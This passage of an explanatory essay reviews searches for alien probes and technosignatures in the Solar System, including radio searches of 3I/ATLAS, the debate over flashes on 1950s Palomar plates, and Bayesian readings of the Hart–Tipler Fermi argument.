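The most sensitive local radio searches have targeted objects passing through the Solar System from interstellar space. Astronomers know of only three: 'Oumuamua, Borisov and 3I/ATLAS, which the ATLAS survey discovered in July 2025. The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb has argued that 'Oumuamua might be an alien craft pushed by sunlight. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) reports that other studies have not supported this idea. Loeb put the chance that 3I/ATLAS is artificial at 30–40%, but it has the gas and dust of a comet, and nearly all other astronomers think it is one.

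When 'Oumuamua passed through the solar system, Breakthrough Listen pointed the Green Bank Telescope at it and found no transmitter. Gertz reports that the search could have detected one as weak as 0.08 watts.

*A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that began about a day after the object's discovery was reported. The team used the Allen Telescope Array for 7.25 hours, looking between 1 and 9 gigahertz for signals confined to a very narrow range of frequencies. Their software found almost 74 million such signals, which only technology is known to produce.

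Nearly all of these had to be human interference, and the team removed it in stages. They first discarded the most crowded frequencies, about 16% of the range, which left 11 million signals. They then used the object's motion. A transmitter accelerating relative to the telescope changes frequency at a rate of

$$\dot\nu = \frac{a\,\nu}{c}$$

where a is the acceleration, ν the frequency and c the speed of light. For 3I/ATLAS this came to 0.15 hertz per second at the bottom of the range and about 1 at the top. Keeping only signals that drifted at between 0.05 and 1.5 hertz per second, to allow for the object's rotation, left about 2 million. Finally, the team compared a beam aimed at the object with one aimed slightly away from it, since a signal equally strong in both must come from somewhere else. They looked at the last 211 by eye, and all were interference.

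The search would have detected a transmitter of 10 to 110 watts, depending on frequency and drift, if it radiated equally in all directions. Other searches were more sensitive over narrower ranges. Sheikh and colleagues report a limit of 0.17 watts from the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues, 2025) reports a limit of 0.1 watts, about a tenth of the power of a cell phone, from the day before the object's closest approach to Earth. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (Li, Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a limit of about 0.003 watts from observations on four dates with China's 500-meter telescope. None of them found a signal.

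The three larger telescopes would easily have detected a 10-watt beacon of the kind Gertz imagines, if it was transmitting at the right frequency during the observations. The Green Bank team observed the object for only 15 minutes in each of four frequency bands, so they would almost certainly have missed a probe that wakes once a century. None of these searches targeted asteroids. Gertz expects most probes to have stopped in the Solar System long ago, so searching two objects that are passing through it is a poor test of his idea.

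### Looking for lights in Earth's shadow

Freitas and Valdes, whose optical searches in the early 1980s found nothing, took the Lagrange points more seriously than Gertz does. Thousands of satellites and millions of pieces of debris now reflect sunlight, which complicates optical searches far more than it did then.

*A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, led by the astronomer Beatriz Villarroel, describes a search inside Earth's shadow, which avoids reflected sunlight. No direct sunlight reaches a satellite there, so anything that shines must make its own light, and very few human spacecraft do. At the height of geosynchronous satellites, about 36,000 kilometers, the shadow covers a circle of sky 8 to 9 degrees in radius.

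The team used existing images from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a camera on a 1.2-meter telescope at Palomar Observatory in California. Its 30-second exposures show objects roughly 600,000 times fainter than the naked eye can see. Of the 11,029 points of light that appeared only once, 262 were in the shadow. After the team removed known asteroids and image faults, one interesting case remained, an uncatalogued object or group of objects in three images taken over 100 minutes. If it was a single object, it moved several times faster than a typical main-belt asteroid, so it may have been an unknown asteroid closer to Earth. A fourth image might have settled the question, but the predicted position fell in a gap between the camera's detectors.

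A second, automated search covered 224,168 images and found 16,693 bright, isolated points that matched nothing in the star catalogs. The team examined only some of these points. It found no trains of flashes in Earth's shadow, although the same software easily found trains from satellites elsewhere in the sky. The method can't detect a dead probe, and confirming a live one would take at least two telescopes observing it at the same time to measure its distance.

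### The flashes of the 1950s

Another way to avoid satellites is to use photographs taken before there were any. Villarroel's group examined glass plates taken with the same Palomar telescope around 1950, at first looking for stars that had since vanished. They found none among 600 million sources, but they did find thousands of star-like points that appeared on one plate and never again. Nine of these points were close together on a plate from April 12, 1950, and three were close together on a plate from July 19, 1952.

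Each exposure lasted about 50 minutes. A satellite shining steadily would have left a streak, but a brief glint from a flat, turning surface would have left a point. If the points are glints from objects in high orbit, there should be fewer of them in Earth's shadow. The group found such a deficit in a catalog of 107,875 points, with a significance of 7.6 standard deviations. They also reported that the points were 45% more likely to appear within a day of a nuclear test.

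Wesley Watters, who had worked with Villarroel on the shadow search, is one of the critics. Watters, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*, argue that nobody has shown any of the points to be a real flash. They calculate that at least 91% of the points belong to a group that earlier researchers had discarded for lying too close to catalogued objects. The points are also more common towards the edges of the plates, as flaws would be expected to be. When Watters and colleagues used a smaller, more carefully filtered catalog of 5,399 points, they found no deficit. They also found that the link with nuclear tests came almost entirely from the dates when the telescope was in use.

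Villarroel, Streblyanska and colleagues (2026), in *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*, reply that the smaller catalog could not have shown the effect. The critics' shadow test used 4,866 of its points, and significance grows with the square root of the number of points, so a real deficit of the same size should have reached only

$$7.6 \times \sqrt{\frac{4{,}866}{107{,}875}} \approx 1.6$$

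standard deviations. They accept that up to two-thirds of their own points may be false, but argue that flaws in a plate cannot follow Earth's shadow around the sky.

The reply is right that the smaller catalog neither confirms nor refutes the deficit, but the argument about flaws is less convincing. Some plates have more flaws than others, so if the plates covering the shadow happened to be cleaner than average, a deficit would appear without any satellites. The square-root rule also assumes that the points are independent, and flaws on the same plate are not. *Independent Replication of Nuclear Test-Transient Correlations and Earth Shadow Deficit* (2026) repeats the analysis on the catalog that Villarroel's group supplied. Repeating the analysis on the same catalog can catch a mistake in the calculations but can't show that the points are flashes.

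Examining the plates themselves has not settled it either. *Microscopy assessment of two multiple-transient candidates* (Yang and Villarroel, 2026) reports that all nine points from 1950 are on the original plate, so the scanner did not create them. Their edges are sharper than those of the stars, which would fit either a very short flash or a flaw in the emulsion. The person who inspected the plate thought flaws were a reasonable explanation, partly because the points are in a corner. A second plate taken elsewhere at the same moment could have decided the question, but Yang and Villarroel found none sensitive enough.

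The best evidence for real flashes comes from another telescope. Yang and Villarroel cite Busko's work on old German plates, where poor optics distorted the images of stars. Some of the unexplained points have the same distortion, which would be expected of light that came through the telescope but not of a flaw in the plate. A real flash could still have a natural cause. Watters and colleagues note that astronomers spent two decades searching old plates for flashes from gamma-ray bursts and found ten candidates that they could neither prove nor rule out.

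### How much of the Solar System has been checked

In 2026 the astronomer Joseph Lazio asked whether present technology could disprove the claim that at least one alien artifact is in the Solar System today. According to Tomaswick, Lazio concluded that we are not even close. One reason is the resolution of the images. The figures below, mainly from *The Search for Technosignatures*, give the width of the ground that one pixel covers.

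| Body | Width of one pixel |
|---|---|
| Moon | 0.5 m at best |
| Mars | 1 m for about 1% of the surface, 100 m for the whole planet |
| Mercury | 250 m |
| Venus | 1 km, by radar |
| Europa (moon of Jupiter) | about 6 m, in narrow strips |
| Moons of Saturn | 1 to 3 km |
| Moons of Uranus | about 10 km |
| Moons of Neptune | about 3 km, for a third of the surface |

In images at 100 meters per pixel, a car-sized probe and most buildings would be invisible. *Solar System Surface Technosignatures* (Henrique, Sheikh and Fields, 2026) likewise concludes that most surfaces have not been imaged finely enough to rule out artifacts. An artifact might also have worn away. On Mars, dust storms, radiation and tiny meteorites could destroy one within a few million years.

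The Moon is the best place to look, because NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed the Apollo landing sites clearly enough to show the astronauts' tracks. In 2013 Paul Davies and Robert Wagner proposed asking volunteers to look through the orbiter's pictures for anything odd. Researchers have since trained software that can pick out the Apollo 15 site, but nobody has searched the whole collection systematically.

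Astronomers also need more than a sighting to identify an object. In 2020 they found an apparent asteroid and named it 2020 SO. Its strange orbit led them to study its infrared light, which matched stainless steel and a plastic, polyvinyl fluoride. It was a rocket stage from NASA's Surveyor 2 mission, launched to the Moon in 1966. The case shows that astronomers can recognize an artificial object among asteroids, though it helped that they knew what human-made rockets contain.

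The Space Review uses such cases against Gertz's 2025 book, which asks how we know that every object we call an asteroid is one. The review points out that astronomers have taken spectra of thousands of asteroids, and that the few that looked artificial were spent rocket stages. This is a good answer to the suggestion that whole asteroids might be disguised transmitters, but a weaker one to Gertz's original proposal of a small probe sitting on an asteroid, because a spectrum combines the light from the whole visible surface. A 4-meter probe on a 300-meter asteroid would take up less than one five-thousandth of that surface.

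Gertz wants SETI to receive a larger share of the $70 billion that he says the world spends on space science each year. The Space Review calls that figure far too high, since NASA, the biggest spender, put a little over $7 billion into science in 2025. It suggests paying for asteroid surveys instead. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's planned NEO Surveyor space telescope will find many more asteroids, whose light and orbits astronomers can check for anything unusual. Even if none is artificial, the surveys may give warning of one that is going to hit Earth.

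## What the absence of known probes says about the Fermi paradox

Nobody has found the kind of probe that Gertz thinks may be near Earth. Long before he wrote, two scientists argued from much the same premises that there are no aliens to send any.

### The Hart–Tipler argument

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, the astrophysicist Michael Hart (1975) began with what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He estimated how fast people could spread through the Galaxy if they sent expeditions to the 100 nearest stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and each colony then did the same. Without pauses between voyages, they would cross most of the Galaxy in about 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that time.

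The Galaxy is about ten billion years old. If aliens exist but haven't had time to arrive, the first spacefaring species took nearly all of that time to appear, and humans followed within about two million years. Hart thought this was too great a coincidence.

In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler considered machines instead of settlers, which avoided the cost and fragility of living crews (Ornstein 1982, *Extraterrestrial intelligence*). He calculated that self-replicating probes with present-day rockets could explore or colonize the Galaxy in less than 300 million years. In a passage quoted on the website Quotewise, he says the initial investment would be less than the cost of running a 10-megawatt beacon for several hundred years. Gertz later made a similar comparison and concluded that people should look for probes, whereas Tipler concluded that nobody had sent any. In *Intelligent Life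 in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler extended his conclusion to the neighboring galaxies.

The argument has four premises:

1. If technological civilizations were common, at least one would have sent settlers or self-replicating probes through the Galaxy.
2. These would have needed only a small part of the Galaxy's age to reach the Solar System.
3. They would still be here, and people would have noticed them.
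4. People have noticed nothing.

Therefore, there are probably no other civilizations in the Galaxy, or very few.

The first premise requires only one expansive civilization, so Hart rejected explanations that depend on what aliens want. A love of contemplation might explain why one species stayed home in 600,000 BC, but it could explain Fact A only if it kept every species at home in every era.

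In *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), Robert Gray objects to naming this argument after Fermi. The phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in 1977, and Fermi's own doubts were about interstellar travel. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler's version of the argument in 1981 when he ended NASA's SETI program for the following year.

### Would people have noticed?

Gertz largely accepts the first two premises, so his case depends on rejecting the third. The strength of that premise depends on what kind of visitor one has in mind. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, points out that if aliens had ever taken over Earth, human evolution would not have run its course. Fact A is therefore very secure as a claim about settlers on Earth, but it gives little reason to rule out a car-sized machine lying dormant on an asteroid.

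Freitas (1983) replied to both men in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System*. Tipler had imagined probes that mine and reorganize whole planetary systems, and the Solar System is plainly intact. Freitas agreed that this rules out greedy civilizations, but not restrained ones. He estimated that a probe that stopped here and built ten copies of itself, each weighing ten million metric tons with fuel, would use up one asteroid about 400 meters wide, and nobody would notice it was missing.

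Two years later, Freitas (1985), in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, went further and called the argument a logical fallacy. Its premises are that if aliens exist, they are *probably* here, and that if they are here, people have *probably* seen them. Because these premises are only probable, the lack of sightings does not prove that aliens do not exist. Freitas is right about that, but he also denied that probability theory could make the argument work, arguing that there are no statistics on aliens. That goes too far, because failing to find something that should be easy to find is a reason to doubt that it exists, even when nobody can say exactly how strong a reason.

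The dispute has changed little since then. A 2019 conference abstract, *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, calls the counter-arguments weak and notes that there is no evidence of probes even in the asteroid belt. But hardly anyone has looked for them there. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) grants that we would expect a probe here if such things exist, but says there is still a lot of space to search.

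Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated how settlements spread when stars move, some planets are unsuitable and colonies eventually die out. Nautilus reports that they found many possible outcomes between an empty galaxy and a fully settled one. The Solar System could lie among settled systems and still have had no visitors for millions of years. This weakens the third premise's claim that visitors would still be here, though the argument applies better to colonies that die out than to the durable machines Gertz has in mind.

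### How much a null result proves

Bayes' theorem shows how far an unsuccessful search should change anyone's mind. Let p be the probability, before any search, that a probe is in the Solar System, and let c be the chance that the searches so far would have found it. If there is no probe, the searches are certain to find nothing. If there is one, they find nothing with probability 1 − c. After the searches fail, the probability that a probe is here becomes

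$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

If p is 0.5 and c is 0.01, the result is 0.4975, so the searches have barely lowered the probability. If c is 0.9 instead, the result is 0.09. If p is 0.9 and c is also 0.9, the result is still 0.47.

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, applied this reasoning to each region separately. They considered probes 1 to 10 meters wide and defined c as the fraction of a region that people have examined finely enough to see one. Starting from even odds, they put the probability that no probe is present at 0.75 or more for Earth, at most about 0.65 for the Moon and about 0.5 for Mars. For the asteroid belt and beyond, c is at most 0.001, so the probability stays at about 0.5.

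They assumed even odds of a probe because nobody knows the real odds. But if Earth, the Moon and Mars each have even odds, and the three are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one has a probe, so even odds are not as neutral as they seem. The formula measures how much the searches have added to what someone already believed, which so far is very little.

Even these values of c may be too high, because a telescope can record a probe without anyone recognizing it. Lazio (2026), in *Technosignatures in the Solar System*, imagines a mirror-like sail about a kilometer wide, roughly as far from the Sun as Jupiter is. Astronomers could detect it easily, but it would be one point of light among more than 100,000 others. Similarly, astronomers listed NASA's Wind probe as a near-Earth asteroid, 2001 DO47, until radar showed its orbit changing abruptly because it had fired its engines.

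Finding no probe is also weaker evidence against civilizations than against probes. Suppose there is an even chance that other civilizations exist and, if they do, a chance q that one of their probes is here now. The same formula gives the probability that civilizations exist, with qc in place of c. If q is 0.1, a search with c = 0.9 that finds nothing lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.48. If q is 1, the same result lowers it to 0.09. So the more confident Gertz is that aliens would have sent probes here, the more a thorough search that found nothing would count against their existence.

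Hart's conclusion gains support as searches improve and still find nothing, as *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) observes. But the search for small probes has barely begun.

### Gertz's explanation of the silence

Both the lack of signals from other stars and the lack of known probes nearby need explaining, but Gertz mainly addresses the first. In his 2021 paper against interstellar signals, he suggests that aliens don't send signals because they have worked out that signaling is dangerous and impractical, and that they send probes instead.

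In a 2017 paper, Gertz proposed a network of nodes through which aliens could communicate constantly without anyone on Earth overhearing. He argues that the nodes send messages to one another in narrow beams, and that Earth happens not to lie in any of them. Stray signals from distant nodes would be too weak to detect. The nearest node would stay undetectable until it picked up our radio leakage and replied.

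Narrow beams are a reasonable explanation for why we haven't detected signals from other stars. Lazio calculates that a transmitter like Voyager's covers about 0.002% of the sky at any moment, so a single link would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of pointing at Earth by accident. A laser's chance would be at least ten thousand times smaller.

But Gertz's nodes also explore nearby stars in search of life, so one of them ought to have sent a probe here. His explanation for the missing signals therefore makes a local probe more likely, and he has to explain why nobody has seen one.

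Gertz titled the first chapter of his 2025 book "Fermi's faux paradox." The word "faux" is fair where probes are concerned, because people have searched so little of the Solar System that a small machine could have gone unnoticed. This removes an objection to Gertz's idea but is not evidence that a probe exists.

### What a quiet probe costs the theory

Gertz doubts that many probes are constantly beaming signals at Earth, but probes could still be dormant, silent or hidden, or wake only once a century. Each of these possibilities makes it less likely that we would have detected a probe, so the failure to find one is weaker evidence against their existence. They also make the idea harder to test.

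Anyone who responds to failed searches by proposing quieter probes should also lower their estimate of the chance that any probe exists. Suppose that, before any search, there is a 25% chance of a loud probe, a 25% chance of a quiet one and a 50% chance of none. Suppose also that searches would find a loud probe with probability 0.9 and a quiet one with probability 0.01. After they find nothing, the chance of a loud probe falls to 3%, the chance of a quiet one rises to 32%, and the chance of none rises to 65%. Any remaining probe is probably quiet, but the total chance of a probe has fallen from 50% to 35%, so it would be a mistake to assign the full 50% to quiet probes.

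The idea that probes stay quiet is also harder to reconcile with Gertz's view that there may be many of them. If each probe has an independent 1% chance of having given itself away, a single probe would very likely have gone unnoticed. With 100 probes, the chance that at least one has been noticed is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. Hart's objection to explanations based on motive also applies, because every probe from every sender would have to stay quiet.

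Some versions of the quiet-probe idea can still be tested. If a probe wakes once a century to listen for radio, there is about a three-in-four chance that it has woken since television spread around 1950, and every such probe will have woken by 2050. If these probes answered promptly, continued silence after 2050 would be strong evidence against their existence. But a probe might first spend longer studying people, or wait for instructions from home. Gertz sets no limit on how long this could take, so silence up to any given date would not refute the idea.

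The "zoo hypothesis," which John Ball proposed in 1973, holds that aliens know about Earth and deliberately leave it alone. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu say it is untestable if the aliens are hiding on purpose, since they could always be better at hiding than people are at searching, but testable if their machines are merely small and far away. Gertz's idea of a sleeping probe on an asteroid is testable, because a good enough survey would find the probe.

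### Does silence point to a galactic government?

In *ET Probes, Nodes, and Landbases*, Gertz (2018) concluded that aliens have already surveyed Earth thoroughly and will contact it in due course. He also wrote that the quietness of the Galaxy "paradoxically implies" that there are many civilizations, living under a system of galactic governance.

We don't know that civilizations are common, and an empty galaxy would also be quiet. If we did know they were common, it would be sensible to infer that they follow a shared rule of silence, because many independent civilizations would be unlikely to all keep quiet by chance. A shared rule would also solve the problem of numerous probes, since the probes would no longer be independent.

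Suppose three possibilities start out equally likely: an empty galaxy, many civilizations under one government, and many civilizations without one. The first two are certain to be quiet, and the third has a 10% chance of being quiet. Observing silence raises the probability of governed civilizations from 33% to 48%, but it raises the probability of an empty galaxy by the same amount. Silence therefore favors governed civilizations over ungoverned ones but not over an empty galaxy, and it lowers the probability of Gertz's claim that there are many civilizations, governed or not, from 67% to 52%.

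There are also reasons to doubt that such a government could work. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy at the speed of light, so a central authority would learn of a breach long after it happened. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu cite calculations in which the control needed to enforce a zoo breaks down on a galactic scale. Crawford thinks the only serious answers to the paradox are that aliens are hiding or that they have always been very rare. He leans towards rarity because he sees no reason for many separate civilizations to obey the same rules.

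### Searching for debris

Searches for artifacts could help distinguish these possibilities, because artifacts accumulate. In Crawford's example, based on the Drake equation, one civilization arises each year and lasts 1,000 years. Only about 1,000 would exist now, and the nearest would probably be thousands of light years away. But about ten billion would have existed over the Galaxy's history, and roughly one star in ten would have had one at some time.

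Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests looking for traces that Tipler's self-replicating probes might have left. Ellery thinks mining scars on asteroids would be hard to distinguish from natural damage. But a probe might have built nuclear reactors from materials on the Moon, which would have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium isotopes. If we found no such ratios, we would still know little about whether other probes had visited without building anything.

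Crawford's own proposal, from 2026, is to search the soil of the Moon and planets for alien industrial debris, which could be there even if no one ever sent a probe. Space industry makes debris, as people have shown in only 70 years. Starlight would push the smallest fragments, such as specks of unusual alloy a thousandth of a millimeter across, out of their home systems, and some would eventually drift into ours. Crawford calls them Arkhipov particles, after the researcher who first suggested looking for alien debris of this kind. He cites work by Pinault and colleagues on what might be found in a single cubic meter of lunar soil.

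Aliens who wanted to leave Earth alone could keep their probes away or silent, but they might be unable to stop the dust from arriving. The proposal might therefore test Gertz's 2018 claim. A governed galaxy would be as quiet as an empty one, but a galaxy with a long history of spacefaring civilizations should contain more manufactured dust. Researchers could learn little from finding none unless they first estimated how much debris a typical civilization produces and how much of it survives the journey. Finding some would show that other civilizations had existed, but not that any had sent a probe here.
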